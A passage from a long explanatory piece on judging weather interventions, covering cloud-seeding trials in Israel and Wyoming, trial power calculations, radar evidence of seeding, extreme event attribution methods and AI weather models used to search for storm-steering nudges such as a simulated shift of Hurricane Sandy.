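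How often to switch also depends on the noise. If a bad hour tends to follow a bad hour, neighbouring hours make the fairest comparison, and *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback* (2024) recommends frequent switching, though the size of the carryover also matters. Using several cities or regions at once gives more random assignments per day. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a design for several regions that adjusts the assignments as data arrive. Its theory covers effects that last for a limited number of periods. Weather interventions may also have effects that last indefinitely and effects that spill over between regions, both of which the paper leaves for later work.

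All these designs assume that nobody reacts to a switch before it happens. A ride-hailing passenger does not know the next hour's price, but traders who discovered the schedule of switches would trade on it, so an operator in a market would have to keep the schedule secret.

### Sixty years of cloud-seeding trials

Cloud seeding usually means releasing silver iodide into clouds that are below freezing but still contain liquid water. The water freezes onto the particles, and the ice crystals grow until they fall as snow or rain. The physics is sound, but seeding may not add a useful amount of water. Benjamini and colleagues review the long series of Israeli trials that tested whether it does.

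| Trial | Years | Size | Estimated increase in rain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel 1 | 1961–67 | 364 days | 15% | 0.009 |
| Israel 2, north | 1969–75 | 388 days | 13% | 0.028 |
| Israel 3, south | 1975–95 | | No benefit | |
| Israel 4, north | 2013–20 | 206 units | 1.8% | 0.40 |

In Israel 1, a crossover trial, researchers randomly chose whether to seed the north or the centre of the country on each suitable day and used the unseeded region for comparison. Israel 2 focused on the basin of Lake Kinneret, an important water source, and used rain nearer the coast, upwind of the seeding, to correct for natural variation. The results of the two trials seemed strong enough for Israel to seed the north routinely from 1975 to 2013.

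Doubts grew during those years. Technical problems sometimes stopped the seeding, and comparing rainfall in seeded periods with rainfall in these gaps suggested an increase of 6 to 11 percent up to 1990 and none by 2002. *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (Rangno and Hobbs, 1995) examined whether both early successes had been "lucky draws". According to *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment*, people also lacked confidence in the statistics because nobody had physical evidence of what caused the extra rain. From 2006, the first desalination plants gave the country another source of water, which was a further reason to check whether seeding was worth its cost.

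Israel 4 tested routine seeding practice on the days when operators would normally have seeded. Its results show why a trial needs a correction for natural variation even when the draw is fair. The seeded units had an average of 15.77 millimetres of rain and the others 13.27, a difference of 19 percent. But a weather model run without information about the seeding had also forecast more rain for the seeded units, 11.90 millimetres against 10.21, or 17 percent more, because the draw had by chance assigned seeding to wetter days. Dividing the observed ratio by the forecast ratio leaves an increase of about 2 percent, rather than the 19 percent that a careless operator might have reported.

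Using the forecast for this correction was new. On unseeded days, the forecast's correlation with actual rainfall was 0.85. In the same trial, the correlation between rain in the target area and rain on the coast was only 0.65. By a rough calculation, the higher correlation halves the number of days a trial needs. The forecasts were about 12 percent too low, but this did not matter because they were too low for both groups. For an optimizer that acts on the weather, the same correction works only if the forecast leaves out the optimizer's action. It is also safer if the operator cannot choose the forecasting model after seeing the results.

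The committee running the Israel 4 cloud-seeding trial planned to run it for eight years but stopped after seven. It calculated that even if seeding truly increased rain by 25 percent, an eighth year would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. The Israel Water Authority then ended routine seeding.

In the United States, Wyoming ran a six-winter crossover trial on two mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. One contractor did the seeding, and a separate body, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, designed and oversaw the experiment. High Country News reported that 118 of the 154 storms that were cold enough also had enough moisture, and that the researchers discarded 18 of the 118 because of contamination. Silver iodide that drifts to the wrong range spoils the comparison in a crossover trial. The estimated effect was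 small and positive, but far too weak to rule out chance. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) added a second estimate from ensembles of simulations, which depends on the model representing clouds correctly.

Long before Israel 4 and the end of the Wyoming trial, the National Academy of Sciences' *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003) found "no convincing scientific proof" that deliberate weather modification worked. It acknowledged strong signs of an effect in some cases, but said these had not passed tests of significance and reproducibility. Cotton, Marler and colleagues (2004), replying for the Weather Modification Association, called the report very disappointing and complained that it had hardly covered the seeding of winter clouds over mountains. That complaint was fair, because the best physical evidence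 later came from such seeding. But the report's demand for reproducibility has held up well, because Israel 4 did not reproduce the field's best-known positive results, which came from earlier trials in Israel.

### How many storms a trial needs

Rainfall varies so much from storm to storm that small effects are very hard to detect. Statisticians usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Because seeding is supposed to multiply rain rather than add a fixed amount, it is convenient to work with logarithms. The number of units needed in each arm of the trial, seeded and unseeded, is then

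n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (ln(1 + g))²,

where g is the increase to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of rainfall. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent (two-sided) and the 80 percent.

If s = 0.5, a storm often brings 1.6 times or about 0.6 times as much rain as a typical one. For an increase of 5 percent, ln(1.05) is 0.049, and n is about 1,650. A good comparison area can remove much of the natural variation, and the following figures assume that it reduces s to 0.2.

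| Increase to detect | Units per arm, s = 0.5 | Units per arm, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,650 | 264 |
| 15% | 200 | 32 |

The planners of Israel 4 expected 35 to 40 units a year. At 40 a year, a trial to detect a 5 percent increase would take more than 80 years with s = 0.5 and about 13 years with s = 0.2. A trial to detect a 15 percent increase would take ten years with s = 0.5 and less than two with s = 0.2. A crossover trial is quicker because seeding one area raises the ratio between the two areas and seeding the other lowers it, so the difference between the two groups of storms is twice the effect. If both areas respond alike, the trial needs only a quarter as many units, or 66 per arm instead of 264.

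In practice, s can stay high even after correcting for the forecast. Israel 4 had 103 units in each arm, and its estimate had a standard error of 0.07, which corresponds to an s of about 0.5 after that correction. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from an 11 percent decrease to a 16 percent increase. The trial therefore does not support routine seeding, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit, such as the 13 percent increase reported in Israel 2.

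Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. If Israel 4 had run for its full eight years, only an estimated increase of at least 11.3 percent would have counted as significant. If seeding really adds 5 percent, most trials of that size would find no significant effect, and every significant estimate would be more than double the true effect. People who hear mainly about the successes will believe the effect is large. The early Israeli figures of 13 and 15 percent are about what one would expect from a lucky trial of a weak treatment. They are also what one would expect if seeding worked in the 1960s and stopped working as the air became more polluted, a possibility that Benjamini and colleagues mention.

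### Following the seeded cloud

A randomised trial of cloud seeding compares rainfall with and without silver iodide, but does not trace the physical steps between the release and the rain. The SNOWIE experiment, carried out over the mountains of Idaho in 2017, observed those steps. An aircraft released silver iodide while flying back and forth across the wind, and radar then showed lines of growing ice and snow downwind, in the same zigzag pattern as the flight track. Natural snow does not form in that pattern, and the cloud on either side of each line showed what the seeded cloud would have been like without seeding. French and colleagues combined the radar images with measurements from probes carried through the clouds by aircraft.

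Friedrich and colleagues then estimated how much snow the seeding had produced. One 24-minute run yielded over 89 million gallons of water, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026). That is about 270 acre-feet (an acre-foot is 1,233 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre one foot deep). Friedrich told the magazine that the team can produce and measure snow, but that the amount was less than they had hoped for.

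This method works because it measures the effect soon after seeding. About an hour after the release, the seeded air is still roughly where the measured wind should have carried it, and the difference between it and the surrounding cloud is mostly caused by the silver iodide. The investigator can therefore identify the effect without a long forecast or data from hundreds of storms.

Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company, says it has similar evidence. KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reported that the company flies its drones in distinctive patterns and looks for matching shapes, or "signatures", on radar and satellite images. It had counted 82 by April 2026. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) describes a test on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula in August. Over about three hours, two drones burned 19 flares in seven groups, containing about 374 grams of silver iodide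 in total. The company's staff found one signature for each group, 17 to 40 minutes after the release, and followed each signature for 42 to 98 minutes. They estimated that the seeding had produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of water, with a mean of 57.6.

Seven radar echoes appeared downwind after seven releases and then drifted with the wind, which is reasonable evidence that the flares had an effect. But light rain was already falling, and the staff knew where and when to look for each signature and outlined it by hand on every radar image. The company reports no comparison flights without silver iodide, so it is hard to say how often someone looking just as carefully would have found a signature when there was none.

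The amount of water is much less certain than the headline suggests. The company used 27 formulas to convert radar echo strength into snowfall, and the middle half of the results fell between 45 and 65 acre-feet. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about 42 and 89. Even this wider range covers only the choice of formula. The company acknowledges that the range leaves out errors in the radar's calibration and the hand-drawn outlines, as well as uncertainty about what happened to the snow below the lowest radar beam, roughly two kilometres up.

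The largest problem may be the baseline. To allow for natural precipitation, the company subtracted 5 dBZ from every echo before converting it to a snowfall rate. Because dBZ is a logarithmic scale, on which ten units mean a tenfold change in strength, this divides each echo by about three. In the company's formulas, echo strength rises roughly with the square of the snowfall rate, so the subtraction multiplies every estimated rate by a little under 0.6 instead of removing a fixed amount of natural snow. A patch of cloud inside an outline that the seeding had not affected would still add more than half of its natural snowfall to the total, unless the radar filter had already deleted its echo. By the same arithmetic, the mean estimate would have been about 100 acre-feet without the subtraction and about 33 with a subtraction of 10 dBZ, both outside the published range.

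Outside scientists have said little about the Alaska test. Friedrich, whose method Rainmaker adapted, told National Geographic that she sees promise in seeding by drone but is sceptical of the numbers the company publishes, and that she worries people are overselling cloud seeding because of the water crisis. In ABC News' *Drones hold secret to producing more rain, engineers say* (2026), the company's chief executive spoke of "provably man-made water", while the independent scientist in the report, Bart Geerts, discussed only whether the silver was safe. The US Government Accountability Office considers the benefits of cloud seeding unproven, according to KSL. Graham (2026), in *A California cloud-seeding company created rain near Homer — and an uproar*, reported that the claimed 19 million gallons amounts to about a hundredth of an inch of rain over 100 square miles.

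Better measurements would help. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes a research project that also seeded clouds by drone. The scientists used two radars and a tethered balloon with a holographic camera that recorded the droplets and ice crystals inside the cloud. Rainmaker sent up balloons with sensors for liquid water and ice, but says the liquid-water readings are very uncertain.

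Drawing lots would help more and cost little. Suppose a company made 14 flights, with real flares on seven chosen at random and dummy flares on the rest. Analysts who did not know which flights carried real flares would try to identify them from the radar images. There are 3,432 ways of choosing seven flights from 14, so identifying all seven correctly would be very strong evidence that seeding produced the signatures. A trial of rainfall totals needs hundreds of units because natural variation hides the effect. Here a few nights might be enough, because a line of ice crystals stands out from its surroundings far more clearly than a few extra millimetres of rain do from a season's weather. The test would show whether seeding left a trace, but not how much water it added.

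### What lies beyond the reach of both methods

A trial estimates the average effect of a particular system under the conditions of that trial. Benjamini and colleagues say that Israel 4 tested current practice in one lake basin and does not prove that seeding cannot work elsewhere. Similarly, if a developer retrains the optimizer halfway through a trial, the data from earlier storms are evidence about the old version. A trial may also mislead if the operator enters only the occasions that suit the system best.

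Randomised trials are impractical for rare disasters because they need too many events. Even a large benefit, such as the nudge's cut in a city's flood risk from 30 to 20 percent, would take about 290 nudged storms and 290 holdouts to detect with 80 percent power. At ten suitable storms a year, far more than any one city faces, the trial would last 58 years. Leaving the 290 holdout storms alone would also cause, on average, 29 more floods than nudging them.

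Unlike randomised trials, physical traces don't require leaving some cases untreated, but they show only an action's early effects. The SNOWIE cloud-seeding experiment could show that a particular band of snow came from the seeding. But radar lines alone cannot show whether the water would otherwise have fallen on the next valley, or whether the whole river basin received more snow that winter. They also cannot settle claims about the effects of seeding days later, such as the accusation that the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker caused the Texas floods of July 2025.

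For the hurricane nudged a week before landfall, instruments could show whether the aircraft seeded the right clouds, whether ice formed, and perhaps whether the air warmed as much as the optimizer had predicted. The operator's claim to have steered the storm would be very doubtful if none of this happened. But even if all of it did, the disturbance would still have to grow over more than six days into a shift of 300 kilometres, and the only evidence for that growth would come from simulations.

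## How attribution science estimates the world without the cause

Climate scientists cannot run a randomised trial of global warming, because they have no second Earth without the warming to use as a holdout. Instead, researchers in extreme event attribution compare the real world with a simulated one to estimate how much warming has changed the probability of a given kind of heatwave, flood or storm. They have done this for about two decades, and parts of their procedure could help to judge an optimizer.

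The field began in 2003, when, as *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* recounts, Allen proposed that scientists could say how climate change had altered an event's probability, even though they could not simply say whether it had caused the event. His method needed two sets of simulations, one of the present climate and one of a world without human emissions. The share of simulations that contain the event estimates its probability, called p1 in the first set and p0 in the second. In 2004, Stott, Stone and Allen applied the idea to the European heatwave of summer 2003.

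### From a disaster to a probability

World Weather Attribution, an international group of climate scientists, has turned the idea into a routine that it can often complete within days of a disaster. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine in eight steps.

Analysts first choose which events to study by the severity of their impacts, such as the number of deaths, and never by the answer they expect. Some bias remains because events that warming has made rarer come up for study less often.

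Researchers then define the event as a single quantity above a threshold, for example the highest three-day rainfall of the year on the central US Gulf Coast. Averaging temperature over a larger region removes more local noise, so the same warming produces a larger probability ratio, p1/p0. Philip and colleagues also prefer physical quantities to deaths or financial losses. Heat deaths in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans, so a study of deaths would mix the effects of the climate and the plans.

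The third step is to estimate from observations how rare the event is now. Weather records are short compared with the average time between rare events, so the analysts fit a curve to the extremes they have, such as the hottest day of each year, and let it change with global temperature. For heat they shift the curve by a number of degrees, and for rain they stretch it by a percentage. The curve at today's global temperature gives p1, and the curve at the temperature of 1900 gives a first estimate of p0. For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, this method gave a probability of about 1 in 500 per year, 2.8 times what it had been in 1900 (95 percent interval 1.7 to 3.8). The group usually leaves the event that prompted the study out of the fit, because including an event chosen for being extreme would exaggerate the trend.

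A fitted trend shows that the odds of an event changed as the world warmed, but something else may have changed at the same time and affected them. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, point out that methods based only on observations are quick and need few resources but cannot rule out such confounding. Removing only the emissions requires a physical model.

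Analysts test a climate model before using it. Its grid must be fine enough, about 25 kilometres for a tropical cyclone. Its extremes should have the same spread as the observed ones and arise for the right physical reasons. Philip and colleagues do not accept a result as robust unless at least two models pass. They describe a study of heat in India for which a whole generation of climate models was unusable. The models showed the hottest afternoon of the year getting much hotter over time, but observations showed no trend because air pollution and irrigation had offset the warming.

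The models that pass then simulate the climate with and without human influence. Since a model may be too wet or too dry, analysts match the event by its rarity instead of its size. The rain behind the 2017 Bangladesh floods averaged 14.2 millimetres a day over ten days, which happens about once in 11 years. In one model the 11-year event was 16.9 millimetres a day, so the analysts used that figure as the model's threshold.

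Researchers then combine the results from models and observations in a weighted average. If the results differ by more than random weather can explain, they widen the uncertainty range. For the Bangladesh rainfall, they widened it by a factor of 3.89. They make no attribution statement if the models and observations show incompatible trends. The last two steps of the protocol cover how exposed and vulnerable people were and how to communicate the findings.

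The stated uncertainty can still be too small, because the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Hannart and colleagues note that researchers typically have 10 to 100 simulations of each world, too few to count events that occur once in a thousand years. *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2025) compares three ways of modelling extremes at several places at once. A standard method tended to overstate the human contribution. It assumes that places which have extremes together continue to do so however severe the extremes become.

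### The European heatwave of 2003

Hannart and colleagues reworked the 2004 study to show what its probabilities imply. The event is a European summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal. The original study put its return period, the average wait between such summers, at 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and 350 to 2,500 years without. For illustration, Hannart and colleagues chose 125 and 1,250 years, so p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008. If warming never prevents a heatwave, then

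necessity = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9
sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1 − 0.992/0.9992 = 0.0072.

The hot summer therefore very probably would not have happened without emissions, but emissions had less than a 1 percent chance of turning an ordinary summer into one like it.

The 0.9 depends on the values chosen from the ranges. Return periods of 100 and 350 years would give 0.71, and 100 and 2,500 years would give 0.96. The 2004 study concluded, more cautiously, that human influence very likely accounted for over half the risk.

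Hannart and colleagues then widened the event from "the summer of 2003" to "at least one such summer in the 200 years up to 2003". If the probability of such a summer in any one year is p, the probability of at least one in 200 years is 1 − (1 − p)^200.

| Event | p0 | p1 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summer of 2003 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| At least one in 200 years, constant risk | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
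| At least one in 200 years, rising risk | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

With the wider event, emissions look both necessary and sufficient. But the second row applies the 2003 risk to all 200 years, which Hannart and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because most of those years were cooler. In the last row, the yearly probability instead climbs steadily from 0.0008 to 0.008, and sufficiency drops to about a half.

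The relevant row depends on who is asking. An insurance contract may cover only 2003, while a government planning for heatwaves has no reason to care about that year in particular.

### How much of the event to keep fixed

The heatwave calculation counts any summer that was hot enough, whatever weather caused the heat. To study events of this kind, researchers fix the greenhouse gases, and in some models the sea temperatures, and let the weather vary freely. Chaos doesn't undermine this method, because it spreads the simulations over the weather that each climate allows, and the researchers need only the proportion that cross the threshold. The drawbacks are that the result describes a class of events rather than one particular event, and that models that can simulate whole climates many times are often too coarse for hurricanes.

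The storyline approach keeps the weather pattern of the actual event and changes the background temperature. For a hurricane, researchers might impose the observed large-scale winds on a detailed weather model and cool the sea to its pre-industrial temperature. Imposing the winds limits how far small, chaotic differences can shift the storm's path. Risser and colleagues stress that the result concerns only the event's magnitude, such as how much more rain fell, and not its probability.

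Philip and colleagues warn of a selection bias in this approach. An extreme event happens only when conditions are close to ideal for it, so almost any change to those conditions weakens it. If a simulation of a cooler world produces less rain, warming seems to have made the storm worse, but a simulation of a warmer world might also have produced less rain. They recommend simulating a warmer world as well, because the comparison with the cooler world is unreliable if the event is weaker in both.

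Re-running the forecast fixes only the state of the atmosphere shortly before the event. *美NASEM发布报告称“极端事件归因”科学领域快速发展* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers feed data on a specific event into a weather model, remove the influence of greenhouse gases and compare the result with what happened. How much of the event remains in the simulations depends on when they start. If they start two days ahead, nearly all of them still contain the storm, much as in a storyline. If they start too early for the storm to be predictable, they spread across the ordinary range of weather for the season, and the method again describes a class of events.

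A storyline would be useless for judging how the nudge changed the hurricane's track, because it fixes the winds that the nudge was meant to alter. It might suit seeding that aimed to reduce rainfall a few hours before landfall. Re-running the forecast is the best method for judging steering, because a nudge has a known time and place, and an investigator can start the paired simulations just before it.

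In *The need for multi‐method extreme event attribution*, Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2025) argue for combining approaches that hold different amounts of the event fixed. This works if the results are not treated as interchangeable. The same cause can increase a storm's rainfall by 10 percent and double the probability of such rainfall.

### The objection that chaos makes it impossible

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks that nobody can attribute a single weather event to human influence. In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, he argues that weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time, and that tiny changes to that state produce different weather after about ten days. People have been altering the atmosphere for far longer than that, so without human influence the weather on any given day would have been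 different. Pielke cites an estimate that it would take a record of about 10^30 years to find two matching weather patterns over the Northern Hemisphere.

Pielke's example is Hurricane Dorian, which reached North Carolina in 2019. A storyline study simulated Dorian over cooler, pre-industrial seas and concluded that climate change had made its extreme three-hour rainfall 8 to 18 percent more likely. Pielke objects that Dorian would not have existed in a world without human influence. He compares the study to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married another man.

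Pielke is right about the weather, but his argument does not show that emissions made no difference to the event. It implies that emissions are a but-for cause of almost every storm, and he accepts that human activities cause specific weather events in this sense, though not predictably. If the European summers of 2003 with and without emissions were independent, the probability that emissions were a but-for cause of the heatwave would be 1 − p0, or 99.92 percent. For an airliner that changed no probabilities, it would be 99.2 percent. The important difference is that emissions made such a summer ten times as likely and the airliner did not, which remains true even though weather is chaotic.

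Pielke also accepts that scientists can detect changes in the statistics of weather and identify their causes. The probability approach does this for a class of events defined by a recent disaster. A particular weather pattern may never recur, but by the illustrative figure above, a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal would occur about once every 125 years in the climate of 2003. According to Wen, Friederike Otto, who founded World Weather Attribution, told reporters that saying smoking causes cancer likewise means that it greatly raises the chance of cancer.

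Attribution scientists disagree, partly over wording, about whether to say that climate change "caused" a specific event. Risser and colleagues write that event attribution does not say this. Hannart and colleagues consider that too timid when the probability that climate change was a necessary cause is as high as 0.9. They also answer an older objection, that an event with many causes cannot be attributed to any one of them. They reply that this assumes a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, which hardly anything is.

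The storyline study of Dorian is more open to Pielke's criticism. It can support the claim that a hurricane in that place, with those winds, drops more rain over warmer water, but it does not estimate whether there would have been a hurricane without the warming. The criticism applies to anyone who reports the percentage without adding that the study takes the hurricane as given.

Critics often quote a 2016 review in which the US National Academies said that definitive attribution of a specific event "in a deterministic manner" is generally not possible. Pielke quotes it, as does the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (2026). The statement rules out only certainty about a single event, so it is compatible with estimating a probability.

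### Where confidence is high and low

The National Academies updated that review in July 2026. *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), their announcement of the update, reports that the field has made much progress in ten years but that confidence still varies widely. Confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold and for large-scale heavy rain, which respond fairly directly to a warmer atmosphere. It is lowest where records are poor, and for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on small, fast motions that global models do not represent.

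Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires fall in the middle of the committee's ranking, according to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*. The science magazine Eos adds that confidence in attributing a specific hurricane or wildfire is still low, despite significant advances. This is a problem for judging a steered storm, because steering works through the motion of the air, the part that models get wrong most often.

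Even for heat, methods can disagree widely. Wen mentions a 2025 comparison of studies of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Some methods estimated that such an event would occur once in 1,000 years, and others roughly once in 50. The Academies recommend that researchers apply several methods to the same event and agree on a common framework, and that groups producing rapid studies submit their work to periodic peer review.

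### Attribution by machine learning

Machine learning makes attribution easier, but it may also make it easier to get the answer one wants. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) tested machine-learning attribution on 17,910 daily records of California wildfires from 2003 to 2020. They trained models to predict whether a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. Then they gave the models the same days with a pre-industrial climate and compared the predicted risks under the two climates.

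The six models were about equally good at telling extreme days from others. Yet on two-thirds of the extreme days, at least one model's estimate showed that climate change had raised the risk and another's showed that it had lowered it. On a typical extreme day, the largest estimate of the risk ratio was 4.66 times the smallest. Averaged over many days, the estimates had the same direction and differed by a factor of only 1.18. The combined estimate was that climate change accounted for 17.5 percent of the present risk of extreme growth (95 percent interval 9.7 to 27.0).

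Each day happened only once, so the data show how often fires grow on days of a certain kind, but many different probabilities for one particular day fit the data equally well. Choosing the model with the best accuracy score does not solve this. In simulations where Chou and colleagues knew the true effect, a common measure of how well a model tells extreme days from others was only weakly related to the error in attribution (a correlation of 0.19). Calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, was a much better guide (0.76). But under a far hotter climate, unlike anything in the training data, calibration's correlation with the error fell to 0.36.

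Chou and colleagues warn that opposing sides in a lawsuit could each pick a model that suits them. Averaging several models doesn't prevent this, since a party can also choose which models to average. An operator defending an optimizer could do the same.

### What carries over to a nudge

For judging an optimizer, the most useful parts of the protocol are the rules that limit the analyst's freedom. They require a written event definition and at least two models that have passed a test, and they allow the analyst to give no answer. The rule for choosing events needs to change, because a flood that the optimizer prevented never prompts an investigation, and studying only disasters would miss its successes. Investigators should analyse every occasion on which the optimizer acted.

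They should also fix the event's time span in advance, because an operator facing a claim would much prefer a longer one. Unlike warming, which raised the risk in summer after summer, a nudge raises it only once, so including later storms reduces the lower bound on necessity. For the small town whose flood risk rose from 5 percent to one in three, that bound was 85 percent. If the event is instead "at least one flood in 20 storms", and the 19 later storms each carry the usual 5 percent risk, p0 is 64 percent and p1 is 75 percent, so the bound falls to 14 percent.

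Sample size is less of a problem than in a trial, because a fast weather model can produce hundreds of simulations of one storm. But running more simulations reduces only the sampling error, not any error in the model itself.

Observations can expose such an error for warming, because the planet has warmed for decades and the weather record contains the effect. For heat in India, for example, the record contradicted the models. A single nudge leaves no trend in the record. Unless the optimizer has acted many times, with holdouts for comparison, the third step of the protocol and the later check of modelled trends against observed ones both lack the data they need.

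The protocol's model tests also don't cover how fast a small disturbance grows, which matters most for a nudge. They check whether a model produces realistic extremes, which is a reasonable standard for a cause as large as global warming. An AI weather model could pass them all and still let a very small disturbance grow too slowly. The selection bias found in storylines could also affect these simulations. If a city floods after a nudge, the real conditions were nearly ideal for a flood, and removing the nudge from a simulation close to those conditions will usually make the flood smaller. Replacing the nudge with other disturbances of the same size would be a fair check. If those reduce the flood as often as removing the nudge does, the simulation is no evidence that this particular nudge made the flood worse.

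Researchers studying epidemics and markets have more causes to separate than those studying weather. In *Approaches, challenges, and applications of climate change impact attribution*, Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues review attempts to trace the effects of climate change on health, harvests and economies. Behaviour, infrastructure and the quality of medical care can affect these outcomes at least as much as the climate does, and researchers find them much harder to assess than the other influences on the weather.

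Many research groups have studied warming with many models, and they can check one another's results. But the operator of an optimizer chooses the nudge, may hold the only detailed record of it, and has a stake in the verdict. The investigator should therefore get the state of the atmosphere just before the nudge from a public weather service, and run the comparison on at least two models that the operator did not build or choose.

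## Checking weather interventions designed by AI models

Researchers can't find a useful nudge by trial and error on real storms, so they search for one in a weather model. The evidence that the nudge works then usually comes from the same model. This is a weak check, because a search for the largest effect also tends to find the model's largest errors. AI models make the search much faster, but they mispredict how very small disturbances grow.

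### Searching for a nudge inside a model

An optimizer starts by looking for places where a disturbance would have the most influence. It adds a disturbance there to the simulated atmosphere, runs the model forward and compares the result with an undisturbed run. Then it keeps the disturbances that helped and tries variations of them.

*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) used a physics-based model to search for interventions that reduce rain. In the simplest version, each candidate intervention changed the wind in a single grid cell. The search ran between 15 and 300 simulations and reported the candidate that left the least rain. Longer searches generally found interventions that reduced rain more.

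AI models allow a quicker method, because one can calculate how much each input to a neural network affects its output. The optimizer can then work backwards from the unwanted rain to the change in the atmosphere that would reduce it most. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, applied this to GenCast, an AI model that produces a forecast by removing noise from a random field in small steps. They steered these steps towards less rain in a target region, which kept the disturbed atmosphere close to weather the model normally produces. Across 219 extreme rain events from 2022, the disturbances cut the forecast rain in the target region by an average of 31 to 85 percent, depending on how strong the disturbances were.

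For comparison, the researchers tried an adversarial attack, which looks for any small change to the input that makes the model's output wrong. It removed 95 percent of the rain. In some of the cases they plotted, the rain vanished with no increase nearby, which they consider unrealistic. Their own method increased rain in neighbouring regions, which makes better physical sense but means that an intervention can protect one district by causing floods in another.

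### Control simulation experiments

Many studies compare a nudged simulation with an un-nudged one and treat the un-nudged run as the known truth. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object that this assumes perfect foresight, because the runs continue past the predictability limit. A real operator has to choose a nudge without knowing what the storm would otherwise do.

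In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun proposed the control simulation experiment, in which the controller must act without knowing in advance how the weather will unfold. One simulation, hidden from the controller, stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller receives imperfect observations of it, estimates its current state, makes an ensemble forecast and chooses a small change. The experimenters apply that change to the hidden simulation, and the cycle repeats.

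Miyoshi and Sun tested small interventions on Lorenz's three equations, whose solutions circle within one of two "wings" and switch between them at irregular intervals. Whenever a forecast predicted a switch, the controller pushed the system by the same tiny amount at every step until the next observation. According to Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, this kept the system in one wing at least 80 percent of the time, provided the forecasts extended far enough ahead. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) contrasts these frequent, adjustable pushes with work from 2005 that allowed only a single intervention.

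Sawada and colleagues then applied the idea to a physics-based simulation of an idealised tropical cyclone. The controller had to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, and it could only remove water vapour near the sea surface. Every hour for three days, it treated the desired pressure as an observation and used 100 simulations to work out which change in humidity would fit it best. The researchers ran six versions, confining the controller to progressively smaller areas, and the storm weakened in all but the most confined. They suggest that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with roughly 100,000 in an earlier study of ocean cooling. The required change was still large, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 percent.

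These experiments could also help train and test investigators, because the experimenters can rerun the hidden storm without the nudges. An overseer could give investigators only the observations of the nudged storm, ask them what the nudges changed, and check their answers against the rerun. In the cyclone study, the hidden storm and the controller used the same model, so the controller had imperfect observations but a perfect model of the storm. Generating the hidden storm with a different model would be a harder and more realistic test.

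### Steering a simulated Hurricane Sandy

Huang and colleagues want to redirect whole weather systems. Besides Sandy, they tried nudges on two other events in the AI model Aurora. One nudge made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C less severe, and the other reduced the moisture carried by an atmospheric river, a long band of humid air, by about 5 percent. They say control needs less than 2 percent of a system's total energy, but this figure comes from simplified equations like Lorenz's, not from the three events.

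*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026) gives the details for Sandy. To find sensitive places, the team released imaginary particles into the simulated wind and measured how quickly neighbours separated. If the distance between neighbours grows by at most a factor s over a time τ, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

Λ = ln(s)/τ.

The team interpreted relatively high values as boundaries between air streams, where a disturbance might determine which stream steers the storm. They picked three such sites in and around the Caribbean and, six days before landfall, changed the temperature and humidity within 300 kilometres of each.

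| Disturbance | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days (km) |
|---|---|
| Three targeted sites | 322.9 |
| Random sites, mean of five draws | 97.6 |
| Random sites, lowest and highest draw | 29.8 and 135.1 |
| Targeted sites, radius cut to 100 km | 18.2 |
| Targeted sites, near-realistic strength | 9.1 |

The disturbances were "small" only compared with the whole atmosphere. Each of the three circles is larger than the United Kingdom, and the nudge warmed the humid air inside them by 13 to 21°C, about 1,000 times what cloud seeding can do, according to the paper. Five days into the forecast, the nudged and un-nudged storms were only 36 kilometres apart, or roughly one grid cell. The gap then grew ninefold in two days, as Sandy turned and met mid-latitude weather systems.

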